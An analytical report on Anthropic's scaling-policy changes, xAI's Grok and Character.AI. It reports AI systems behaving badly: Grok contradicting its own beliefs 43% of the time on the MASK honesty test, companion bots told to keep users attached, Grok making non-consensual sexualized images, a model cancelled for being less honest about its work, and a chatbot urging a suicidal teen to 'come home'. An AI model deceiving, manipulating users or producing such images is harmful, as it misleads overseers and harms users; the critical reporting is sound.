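In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which was still current in early December, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the appendix doesn't require a pause. This is a stated intention, so Anthropic could consider a pause and decide against it without breaking the policy.

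### Testing the reasons for dropping the pause

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite: its thresholds had proved ambiguous, governments had acted slowly, and a single company couldn't put the strongest protections in place. Some of these reasons support the change better than others.

Ambiguous thresholds should be improved, but they are a weak reason to drop the pause, because Anthropic already had a sensible way to handle doubtful cases. It could add the protections anyway, as it had done with Opus 4.

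No law had replaced the voluntary promise because governments moved slowly. Williams and Freund answer that, by Anthropic's own logic, the company should therefore have campaigned harder for regulation, and in March 2026 they thought its efforts fell short. Amodei has since published an outline for a law that would include limits on how fast AI is developed.

The argument that one company can't do it alone is the best of the three. Anthropic quotes a RAND report that calls Security Level 5, meant to stop the world's most capable hackers, "currently not possible". A promise to pause until Anthropic reached that level could become a promise to stop indefinitely. If less careful companies carried on, they would set the pace, which is also the argument for taking part. But the standard that Anthropic moved to its list of recommendations was the less demanding Level 4. Anthropic also acknowledged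 that no company had yet had to stop while careless competitors went ahead, so it gave up the promise before that situation had arisen.

A simpler, commercial explanation is that a pause would have let competitors take Anthropic's customers, and the company was getting close to a threshold. On February 10, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 did not qualify as able to do an entry-level researcher's job, but that this was becoming harder to rule out and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It announced two days later that it had raised $30 billion, and it abolished the threshold two weeks after the February 10 statement.

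The timing fits both explanations, because a company that sincerely feared losing its influence would also drop the promise as a threshold came near. The explanations differ more over promises that would have demanded little of Anthropic. Williams and Freund suggest some, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or requiring the board's approval before it releases a model above a certain level of capability. A wish to keep its freedom of action explains why Anthropic left these out, while worries about careless competitors do not.

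The change still has some merit. Under the old rules, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger a very expensive pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to admit it. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They disliked version 3.0 at first but came to think honesty about its limits was better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep.

### The dispute with the Defense Department

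On the day Anthropic published version 3.0, Amodei met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who was demanding that the company drop a different set of restrictions. Anthropic had signed a contract with the Defense Department in July 2025 worth up to $200 million, and the military was using Claude on classified networks. The department wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to most military uses but refused to allow the mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement.

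Hegseth gave Amodei until that Friday, February 27. He threatened either to invoke a law that could compel Anthropic to cooperate or to declare the company a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might let a foreign enemy sabotage American systems. Amodei publicly refused, arguing that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. On Friday, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. It said its contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, although it had accepted the wording about lawful purposes.

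Anthropic sued in March. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the court that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars. The danger was real because companies that work for the military might also have had to stop using Claude, though Rao had a legal reason to estimate high. On March 26 a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, blocked the designation and Trump's order while the case continued. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, which the department had made under a different law.

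When Amodei refused, the government was openly threatening Anthropic's business, and he could not have counted on what the company gained from the dispute. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend, and many AI researchers, including some at competitors, supported Anthropic. His refusal is stronger evidence of conviction than any of Anthropic's release decisions up to then. But it concerned how people use AI, so it is weaker evidence of whether Anthropic would hold back a model that it thought was dangerous in itself.

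### Mythos and Fable

On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available, because it was too good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. About 50 organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, got access through a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic wanted the people who maintain important software to find and fix flaws before attackers had an equally capable model to exploit them.

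Anthropic restricted Mythos on its own judgment. Nothing in its safety framework required this, as the company had removed the policy's reference to hacking six weeks earlier. The decision reflects well on Anthropic's judgment but rather badly on the policy, because hacking was the first danger that led the company to keep a finished model from the public after it rewrote the policy.

On June 9 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. When Fable's safeguards detect a request in a risky area, they can pass it to a weaker model. Users then get a worse answer rather than a refusal, so Anthropic is less likely to lose a customer whose request was harmless. Someone looking for help with an attack gets only what the weaker model can do. Honest security researchers can also get worse answers, because their questions look much like an attacker's.

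The nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 may have had several causes. Anthropic was short of computing power. In late March it tightened limits on subscribers' use of Claude at busy times, and it charged five times as much for Mythos Preview as for Claude Opus 4.6, which suggests that the model was expensive to run. Anthropic might not have been able to serve Mythos to everyone in April even if it had wanted to.

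The announcement was also valuable publicity for a company preparing to sell shares. Bloomberg reported that the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had called in the heads of large banks to discuss the model. Still, public evidence suggests the warning was not mostly marketing. Epoch AI reviewed that evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear that the model was much better at finding flaws in practice.

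Scarce chips could explain why Anthropic waited, but not why it then added safeguards that made the public product worse for some paying customers. A weaker model is cheaper to run, but the saving is small if the safeguards catch few requests. Anthropic also committed $100 million in free usage to the Glasswing partners, which is an odd use of scarce computing power unless it wants the work done. Caution probably shaped both releases. Because the shortage meant Anthropic had less to lose by waiting, the nine-week wait is weaker evidence of caution than the safeguards are.

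### The research threshold and the November statement

By autumn Anthropic was getting close to the last threshold in its policy. The company considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI appears to be doubling the rate of progress. In the example in version 3.4 of the policy, AI normally improves ninefold in a year, because computing power and the efficiency of training methods each improve threefold. Doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, so AI would improve 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

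On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. In the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company says it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself. Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

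The announcement supports the case for version 3.0 and also shows what Anthropic gave up. Under the 2025 policy, a model that accelerated research this much would have needed security against theft by governments. Anthropic could be candid in 2026 because doing so committed it to very little. It might have been much slower to reach the same conclusion if that had meant stopping until the security was ready.

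Eight days later, on the eve of Anthropic's stock market debut, a group of critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They also wrote that it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and concluded, "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signers include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the mathematician Peter Scholze, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe and the psychologist Steven Pinker. In *AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

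In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety says it led the statement, but in its earlier press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), it wrote that it "joined" the coalition. Some signers have business interests in the matter. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which depends on developers sharing their models.

Anthropic has plainly weakened its pledges. It made the spring 2025 changes more quietly, recording them in brief notes that few people outside the field would read, but it published version 3.0 with a long explanation.

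### The delay in training

Amodei responded to the criticism in an essay on November 30, in which he again rejected a complete halt and defended Anthropic's record. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, he said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if necessary.

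Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the company announced the delay. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of the public offering, that is an increase of roughly $105 billion. The delay may not have been the whole reason, because rumors had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to break widely used encryption. Still, announcing the delay had no obvious financial cost for the founders.

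Readers of the online forum LessWrong argued about whether the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't check this without seeing the company's schedule. Another commenter pointed to the staff Anthropic was moving to safety work, which is harder to dismiss. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already reassigned dozens of technical employees indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Those people are scarce and expensive, and their old teams will presumably work more slowly without them.

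Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. Its record since 2022 supports this view. The essay contains an example of each. Amodei proposed that, after training a significantly more powerful model, a company should have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait.

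## xAI: Musk's warnings about AI and the design of Grok

xAI is the company Elon Musk founded in 2023, five years after he left OpenAI's board. Its main product is Grok, a chatbot built into X, the social network that Musk bought in 2022 when it was still called Twitter. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and later renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence. Musk has warned about AI for longer and in stronger terms than almost any other founder, yet Grok has had looser guardrails than its main competitors. In December 2025 and January 2026, people used it to make an estimated 3 million sexualized images in eleven days, some of which appeared to show children.

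### From the pause letter to xAI

Musk founded X.AI Corporation in Nevada on March 9, 2023 (eNCA, *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*). Later that month he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he had helped fund, calling on all labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In April he told the television host Tucker Carlson that he would build "TruthGPT", an alternative to ChatGPT (Associated Press, 2023, *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’*). By then he had reportedly bought thousands of Nvidia processors. He announced xAI on July 12 with a founding team of twelve men, most of whom had worked at Google or DeepMind (Metz and McBride, 2023, *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*).

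Musk was already starting an AI company when he signed the letter asking AI labs to pause. Reid Hoffman, a former OpenAI director with an AI startup of his own, told Metz and McBride that he looked "a little bit askance" at this. Hoffman was a competitor, but his suspicion was reasonable. The letter covered only models stronger than GPT-4, so a pause would have helped xAI catch up without restricting it. xAI had no model yet, and could have spent the six months hiring, buying chips and training one up to GPT-4's level while OpenAI paused.

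Musk may still have been sincere when he signed the letter. He had been calling AI a threat to humanity since 2014. At xAI's launch he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this wasn't realistic, so xAI would try to build it well. He had adopted this argument for taking part within four months of signing the letter.

In August 2024 Musk also supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic risks and allowed the state to sue them over disasters. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. Musk's support took only a post on X, but xAI would have had to obey the law, so his support is better evidence than the pause letter that he sincerely fears severe harm from AI.

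### Would a truth-seeking AI be safe?

Musk also had a theory about what kind of AI to build. He told Carlson that a "maximum truth-seeking AI" that tried to understand the universe would be less likely to destroy humanity. At the launch in July he added that humanity is much more interesting than its absence, so a curious AI would want to keep it. His reasoning has three steps:

1. An AI trained to seek the truth will want to understand the universe.
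2. People are among the most interesting things in the universe.
3. An AI that finds people interesting will keep them alive.

The third step doesn't follow. Biologists find mice interesting and kill millions of them to learn more. A curious AI could study a few captive people, or run experiments on them that no ethics board would allow. If people were using land and energy that it wanted for a more interesting project, its curiosity would be a reason to get rid of them. An AI could also understand perfectly what people value without valuing it. Even if the argument worked, it would show only that people survive, and they could still live very badly.

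The first step has a more practical problem, which is that a developer can't directly reward a model for finding the truth, only for giving answers that people or tests mark as true. The model may learn to aim for the truth, or it may learn to give answers the graders like, in which case their mistakes and opinions become part of what it treats as true.

Musk's argument for making AI curious is close to a better argument for making it honest. He complained to Carlson that ChatGPT "is being trained to be politically correct", and he has often said that forcing an AI to say things it believes are false teaches it to deceive. An honest AI would be much easier to control, because people could ask what it was doing and believe the answer. Any lab could accept this argument without sharing Musk's politics. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model was less honest with users about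 its work.

xAI has since used the truth-seeking claim in court. In a suit against Colorado's AI Act, it argued that the law would force it to abandon its "disinterested pursuit of truth" and promote the state's views on matters such as racial justice, according to Mealey's' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act*. Musk had told Carlson in 2023 that he was a "big fan" of regulating AI. He can consistently want laws against catastrophe and oppose laws about bias, and his support for SB 1047 suggests that he does.

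### OpenAI, politics and X

Musk also had several reasons for founding an AI company that were unrelated to extinction risk. He was angry with OpenAI. "I came up with the name and the concept," he told Carlson, complaining that it had allied itself with Microsoft and was no longer a nonprofit. He also thought ChatGPT had a left-wing bias. He had called it "scary good" in a message to Altman days after its release, but he later collected examples of what he saw as its censorship.

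X also needed help, because many advertisers had left after Musk took over. Grok gave people a reason to pay for the site, since xAI at first offered it only to X's top tier of subscribers. In return, X gave xAI a constant supply of posts to train on and a very large audience. xAI said at its launch that it was separate from X's parent company but would "work closely" with it. xAI then bought X in March 2025.

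Any of these motives could have been enough to found xAI, so the founding is weak evidence of how much the fear of extinction mattered. The company's legal form is better evidence. Musk set up xAI as a Nevada benefit corporation, a legal form similar to Anthropic's. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had dropped this status by May 2024 without announcing it. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI, alleging that it had abandoned its mission.

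### Grok's personality

xAI released Grok in November 2023 and promised that it would "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". It also advertised Grok's "rebellious streak". A lab creates a personality like this partly through training and partly through the system prompt, which it can change in minutes.

In July 2025, xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well supported. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler on X. xAI apologized and blamed an update that had, for 16 hours, made Grok imitate users' extremist posts.

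That same week, xAI released a new model, Grok 4. Users noticed that when asked for its opinion on contested subjects, such as Israel and the Palestinians, it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering. xAI explained that Grok reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI, but that xAI had made it, so it looked up what the company or Musk thought. xAI then changed Grok's instructions. The fault was probably an accident, but looking up the owner's opinions is not an impartial way to find the truth.

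### xAI's safety framework

A defender of Musk could fairly argue that Grok's rude personality doesn't show whether he is sincere, because the risk he fears is human extinction. How xAI handles severe risks is a fairer test of his sincerity.

In May 2024 xAI was one of 16 companies that promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. In February 2025 it published a draft that applied only to future models. It promised to finish the framework within three months but missed the deadline. It then released Grok 4, which Musk called the smartest AI in the world, without a system card. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who was working on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's approach to safety "completely irresponsible". On August 20, six weeks after the launch, xAI published the finished framework and a short report on Grok 4's tests.

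xAI's framework covers malicious use, such as weapons and hacking, and loss of human control. Unlike many other frameworks, it sets numerical limits for releasing a model. For malicious use, Grok must answer fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden requests on subjects such as biological weapons. For loss of control, Grok must lie less than half the time on a test called MASK.

MASK first uses neutral questions to find out what a model believes. It then gives the model a reason to say something else, such as a role as publicist for a company with a scandal, and counts how often the model contradicts its own belief. Grok 4 lied 43% of the time, which was within xAI's limit of 50%. The test applies deliberate pressure, so this doesn't mean that Grok lied in 43% of ordinary conversations. Still, it is odd for a company that bases its case for safety on truth to set such a high limit, which its newest model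 already met.

The Center for AI Safety helped create MASK. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, was advising xAI when the company launched, according to Metz and McBride, so Musk had access to someone who takes the risk of extinction from AI seriously.

xAI's AI safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, according to two people with knowledge of the team cited in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. Similar teams at OpenAI and other competitors had dozens of members.

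Competition doesn't explain well why xAI didn't hire more safety researchers. Bloomberg reported in mid-2025 that the company was burning about $1 billion a month, or roughly $33 million a day. Thirty more researchers paid $1 million a year each would have cost $30 million a year, less than xAI burned in a day. Founders can argue that a very expensive precaution would have made them lose the race, but xAI could easily afford this one. Its decision not to hire them suggests that Musk's fear of severe harm, even if sincere, had little influence on how he ran the company.

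### The push for users

After leaving his government job in May 2025, Musk was constantly at xAI's offices and sometimes slept there. Grok was dozens of places behind ChatGPT in Apple's ranking of free apps. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that in meeting after meeting he promoted a new metric called "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent talking to Grok.

xAI had already begun to change its attitude to sexual material weeks before Musk's return, when it asked the staff who train Grok to sign a waiver accepting that they would be exposed to disturbing content, including sexual content. It had previously advised people on several teams to skip such material so that Grok would not learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025, according to two people, it had changed that advice, and one team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations.

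In July xAI released Ani, an anime-style companion in a short black dress. The Post found Ani's instructions in the Grok website's source code. They told Ani to expect "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" from the user and to be extremely jealous. Other companions had instructions to leave people "wanting more" and bring up a fun question or a story if the conversation stalled.

These instructions are stronger evidence than the interviews because they come from the product. OpenAI had accidentally made ChatGPT flatter people, but xAI explicitly instructed its companions to keep people attached. This is consistent with xAI judging itself by how many seconds people spend talking to its chatbot.

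In August xAI added a "Spicy" mode to Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, letting users turn AI-generated images into sexualized clips. According to Gold's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*, Musk posted that spicy content had helped earlier technologies such as VHS succeed.

### Image editing for everyone on X

In December 2025, according to a lawsuit Virginia later filed, xAI gave all X users Grok's tools for making and editing images (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Anyone could reply to someone else's photo, tag Grok and ask for a change, and Grok would post the result publicly. Late that month users discovered that Grok would edit photos of real women, without their consent, to show them in bikinis or less. The women's own followers could see the results.

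Other image generators have produced illegal material, but the largest AI companies generally put strict limits on editing photos of real people. David Thiel, a former chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told the Post that Grok was "completely unlike" any other image-altering service because it let such pictures spread so fast and widely.

Two sources told Siddiqui and colleagues that safety staff at X had repeatedly warned managers, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could let people make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. One former worker on the image generator said that requests to "undress" someone had been common since the spring, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. X's main defense against child abuse images compared uploads with a database of known illegal pictures, so it could not detect one that Grok had just made.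 X's safety staff also had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact.

The warnings apparently didn't persuade Musk. Shortly before the flood of images, he told staff at a meeting that he was unhappy about restrictions on Grok Imagine, a source told Gold. Around the same time, three senior employees announced that they were leaving: the head of product safety, the leader of a team on safety in training, and the leader of the work on Grok's personality. Gold doesn't report their reasons, which may have been unrelated.

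Ashley St. Clair, a writer whom Grok users targeted and who has a child with Musk, said he often showed her messages telling xAI's engineers to make Grok "more based", which roughly means bolder and less politically correct. Her custody fight with Musk is a reason to treat her account with caution, but it fits what the employees said.

### How many images

Two organizations and a researcher tried to measure the problem. Gold describes a study by AI Forensics, a European nonprofit. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports an analysis by Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher. The largest estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (2026) describes its method.

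| Who counted | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | December 25 to January 1 | More than 20,000 random images made by Grok | 53% of images of people showed someone in minimal clothing, and 2% of images showed people who looked 18 or younger |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | Images that the Grok account posted on X | About 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour |
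| CCDH | December 29 to January 8 | A random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images | About 3 million sexualized images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children |

Both studies found thousands of images an hour, but CCDH's total works out at about 11,400, 70% more than Oh found. The studies covered different periods and probably used different criteria for which images to count, so the gap isn't surprising.

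The figure for children is less certain. If 23,000 out of 4.6 million images appeared to show sexualized children, that is 1 in 200, so CCDH's sample would have contained about 100 of them. With a sample of that size, chance alone could make the true number about a fifth higher or lower. Judging someone's age from an AI-made picture adds more uncertainty, and a sexualized picture of a child is not always illegal. News reports that treat the figure as a count of child abuse images therefore overstate the evidence. CCDH is also a longtime opponent of Musk, and X sued it in 2023 and lost in the trial court. But even if the true number were a tenth of CCDH's estimate, it would be more than 2,000 images in eleven days.

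Nobody knows how many of the adults in the pictures had consented to them. Copyleaks, which detects AI-made content, thought the trend may have begun with adult performers who asked Grok to sexualize their own photos for publicity. It found that users almost immediately began making similar requests about women who had apparently not consented.

Meanwhile, Grok's average daily downloads worldwide were 72% higher from January 1 to 19 than in the same period of December, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower that Siddiqui and colleagues quote. Grok also rose into Apple's top ten free apps, and Musk boasted about its rankings while criticism of the images was growing. The figures don't show how many people downloaded Grok to undress people in images, since the editing tools were also new and Grok was widely in the news. But the scandal didn't stop Grok's growth, so xAI had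 no immediate commercial reason to fix the problem.

### xAI's defense and its restrictions

In a November 2026 statement, the company blamed the users who made such images, saying they had deliberately broken its rules and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It said that it had acted promptly to tighten those safeguards, that it now checks every prompt before making an image and every image afterwards, and that it reports offenders to the police. In January, Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok" and blamed "adversarial hacking" for anything unexpected.

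Musk's denial covers only naked images, whereas most complaints were about images of people in underwear, bikinis or sexual poses. If Grok complied with about 90% of requests to undress people, as the former worker estimated, most users didn't need a jailbreak, though some did trade them. Virginia also alleges that xAI, in its published system prompts, told Grok to "assume good intent" and told it that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean a person was underage.

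xAI could have used better guardrails. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that a company can scan a picture for children and make the model more careful if it finds any. He added that this slows down answers, takes more computing power and sometimes blocks harmless requests. xAI's competitors had already accepted these drawbacks.

xAI first limited image generation to paying subscribers, which cut off most users but left the tool's abilities unchanged. Virginia alleges that this "simply made that generation profitable". On January 14, X announced that the Grok account could no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also said that it would block users from making such images where they were illegal, and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app.

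The Illinois Attorney General, who joined other states in demanding more from xAI that month, acknowledged that these measures seemed to have reduced the volume of sexualized images. But the Post found that Americans could still make such images in the Grok app after the announcement. Reuters reporters then uploaded photos of themselves and colleagues. In their first round of tests, Grok produced sexualized versions in 45 of 55 attempts, even though the reporters had often told it that the person did not consent. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini refused similar requests.

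CCDH found that nearly 30% of the sexualized images of children it identified were still on X a week or more later. After the scandal, xAI began advertising for more safety staff, whom it could easily have afforded to hire a year earlier.

xAI and X sent the American hotline for child exploitation 116,850 reports in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026, an increase of 88%, according to Oregon's complaint, as quoted by Silverman. Oregon treats the rise as evidence of weak safeguards, but a company that started looking harder would also file more reports. A more damaging figure from the complaint is that fewer than 13,500 of the more than 135,000 reports xAI had sent since the beginning of 2025 initially contained enough information for investigators to act on.

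### Inquiries and lawsuits

Malaysia and Indonesia soon blocked Grok temporarily, and India ordered X to review it. On January 16 California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, giving the company five days to explain what it was doing about the images (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*). Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened an investigation and published an update on it in October. Le Monde reported in March that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value.

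The European Commission began its own inquiry in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. It had not reached a decision by December 3, when the legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) pointed out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that X had filed three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok. In one of them, X rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had a legal duty to include Grok because it is either part of X or closely connected to it. She also cites unproven accusations that xAI trained Grok on child abuse material.

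American states and cities are suing over what xAI told the public. The City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026), filed in March, accuses X, xAI and SpaceX of violating the city's consumer protection law. Virginia and Oregon filed similar suits on November 23. They allege that, to win users, the companies advertised safeguards they had removed or never built. Virginia claims that Musk led a decision to set Grok apart through sexual content, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). Both states also allege that Grok can still make non-consensual sexual images and tells people how to get around its limits.

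New Mexico followed on December 1 with an 83-page complaint that names Musk personally (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*). The state alleges that employees, testers and users had repeatedly warned the companies, and that xAI trained Grok on photos from X without permission. It wants $5,000 for each willful violation (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images*), while Virginia is asking for $2,500. If courts count each image as a violation, penalties for even a small part of CCDH's estimate would be expensive. At $5,000 each, 10,000 images would come to $50 million.

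No court has ruled on any of these claims. Virginia's and Oregon's complaints draw heavily on news investigations, including anonymous accounts like those the Post published, so the three states' complaints are less independent of the journalism than they may look. The states may get better evidence if the cases go ahead, because they could demand the companies' internal messages and question Musk under oath about who loosened Grok's guardrails and why.

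xAI also sued in July 2026 to stop Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, the first such ban in the country, according to ABC News' *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026). Four months later, it declared that explicit images of real people made without their consent had "no place" in Grok. The lawsuit seems at odds with that statement, although a company can oppose what a law forbids and still object to how the law is written. The European Union's ban on nudification tools took effect on December 2, so xAI is now legally required to keep that promise there.

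## Character.AI: leaving Google because it would not release a chatbot

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 because they thought it was too cautious. It would not release a chatbot they had built there. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, left OpenAI partly because they thought it was too careless. Shazeer and De Freitas's company, Character.AI, let anyone aged 13 or over talk to invented characters for as long as they liked. It attracted more than 20 million monthly users and was later sued over children who had harmed or killed themselves. The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

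### The chatbots Google kept back

De Freitas, who also publishes under the surname Adiwardana, led the work on Meena, a chatbot that Google announced in January 2020. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) describe training it on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. They judged each reply on whether it made sense and whether it was specific to what the other person had said. They added the second criterion because a bot that always answers "I don't know" often makes sense. Meena scored 79%, compared with 86% for people and 56% for an earlier prize-winning chatbot, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google says its new chatbot Meena is the best in the world*.

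This way of scoring rewards a chatbot for pretending to be a person. In the paper's example, somebody says they love tennis. Replying "That's nice" fails the second question, but replying that you can't get enough of Roger Federer passes, even though a chatbot has never watched him play. Claiming to be a fan does make the chatbot more pleasant to talk to.

Shazeer co-invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern chatbots, and worked with De Freitas on LaMDA, Meena's successor. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) gave the model one opening line, in which it introduced itself as Mount Everest. It then stayed in character in 91% of its replies. Character.AI later built its business on this ability.

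The same paper found that making the model bigger improved its conversation but barely improved its safety. Training it on about 8,000 conversations labeled by paid workers made it safer, and LaMDA also discarded candidate replies with poor safety scores before choosing among the rest. But the paper reported that rare inappropriate replies remained a problem. The workers were disproportionately aged 25 to 34, so the tests could reveal little about how teenagers would use such a chatbot.

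Google told MIT Technology Review that it would not offer a public demo of Meena until it had checked the model for safety and bias. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that executives repeatedly refused to let the two men release their chatbot, at least once because it fell short of Google's standards for safety and fairness. Google was also protecting its reputation. Its head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff in December 2022 that a mistake would do more damage to Google's than to a startup's.

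Shazeer gave a similar explanation in an April 2023 interview, which Kentucky's complaint against Character.AI quotes. He said that large companies worried about "launching products that can say anything", and that a startup could move faster because the decision to launch depends on how much a company stands to lose or gain. His reasoning holds for the risk to the company but not for the risk to users, since a chatbot that gives a suicidal teenager a terrible answer does the same harm whoever owns it.

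He was promoting Character.AI when he said this, so a memo he wrote while still at Google is better evidence of his motives. The Journal reported that in the memo, called "Meena Eats the World", he predicted that the chatbot could replace Google's search engine and bring in trillions of dollars. He evidently thought Google was wasting an enormous opportunity.

Kentucky alleges in its complaint that the founders knew Google considered the technology too dangerous and released it anyway. Part of this doesn't fit the dates. The complaint places Google's decision to withhold LaMDA after a June 2022 controversy, when a Google engineer claimed the model was sentient, but Shazeer and De Freitas had founded their company in November 2021. The allegation is better supported for Meena, which Google withheld while they worked there.

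### A product built for role-play

Character.AI opened to the public on September 16, 2022, about ten weeks before ChatGPT. Users make a character by writing a name, a description and sample dialogue, and the model predicts what that character would say next. Other people can then talk to it. By August 2025 there were reportedly more than 100 million characters, too many for staff to check by hand. Some claimed to be psychologists or doctors, and others were cartoon characters popular with small children.

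Open-ended role-play has its own dangers. Unlike a conversation about homework, a romantic role-play has no set end and can go on for months. Users want the model to stay in character, even when the character is jealous or cruel, because a refusal spoils the story. A filter also cannot easily distinguish a remark about dying that is part of the story from one that the user means.

The company let teenagers use its service from early on. Its terms set a minimum age of 13, or 16 in the European Union, and users only had to type in a date of birth. When the phone app launched in May 2023, Apple's store rated it suitable for ages 12 and up.

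The company also had financial reasons to want people to keep talking. In March 2023 investors valued it at more than $1 billion although it had no revenue (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*), so heavy use was the main success it could show them. That May it began selling a $9.99 monthly subscription that let users skip the queue at busy times and gave characters better memories. Subscribers paid the same however long they talked, and longer conversations used more computing power, so unlike a site funded by advertising, the company did not earn more from each extra minute. But the subscription's features were most useful to people who talked to characters constantly. Kentucky cites more than 2 billion minutes of use a month, an average of about 100 minutes for each of 20 million users, though some spent hours a day.

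Character.AI had some guardrails at launch, so Kentucky goes too far when it claims that the company released its product without any safety measures. A notice in each chat reminded users that everything characters said was made up, and a filter blocked pornographic material. To their credit, the founders kept the filter even though many users petitioned against it. xAI, by contrast, later built companions for Grok with sexual content as a selling point. But Character.AI launched without a separate version for teenagers, parental controls or a message directing suicidal users to a hotline.

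### Sewell Setzer and the lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. For months he exchanged romantic and sometimes sexual messages with a chatbot modeled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times that Sewell had told the chatbot about his suicidal thoughts, and that it had once tried to talk him out of them. In their last conversation he wrote about coming home to her, which a person who remembered the earlier messages might have recognized as a reference to suicide. The chatbot, still in character, urged him to come home.

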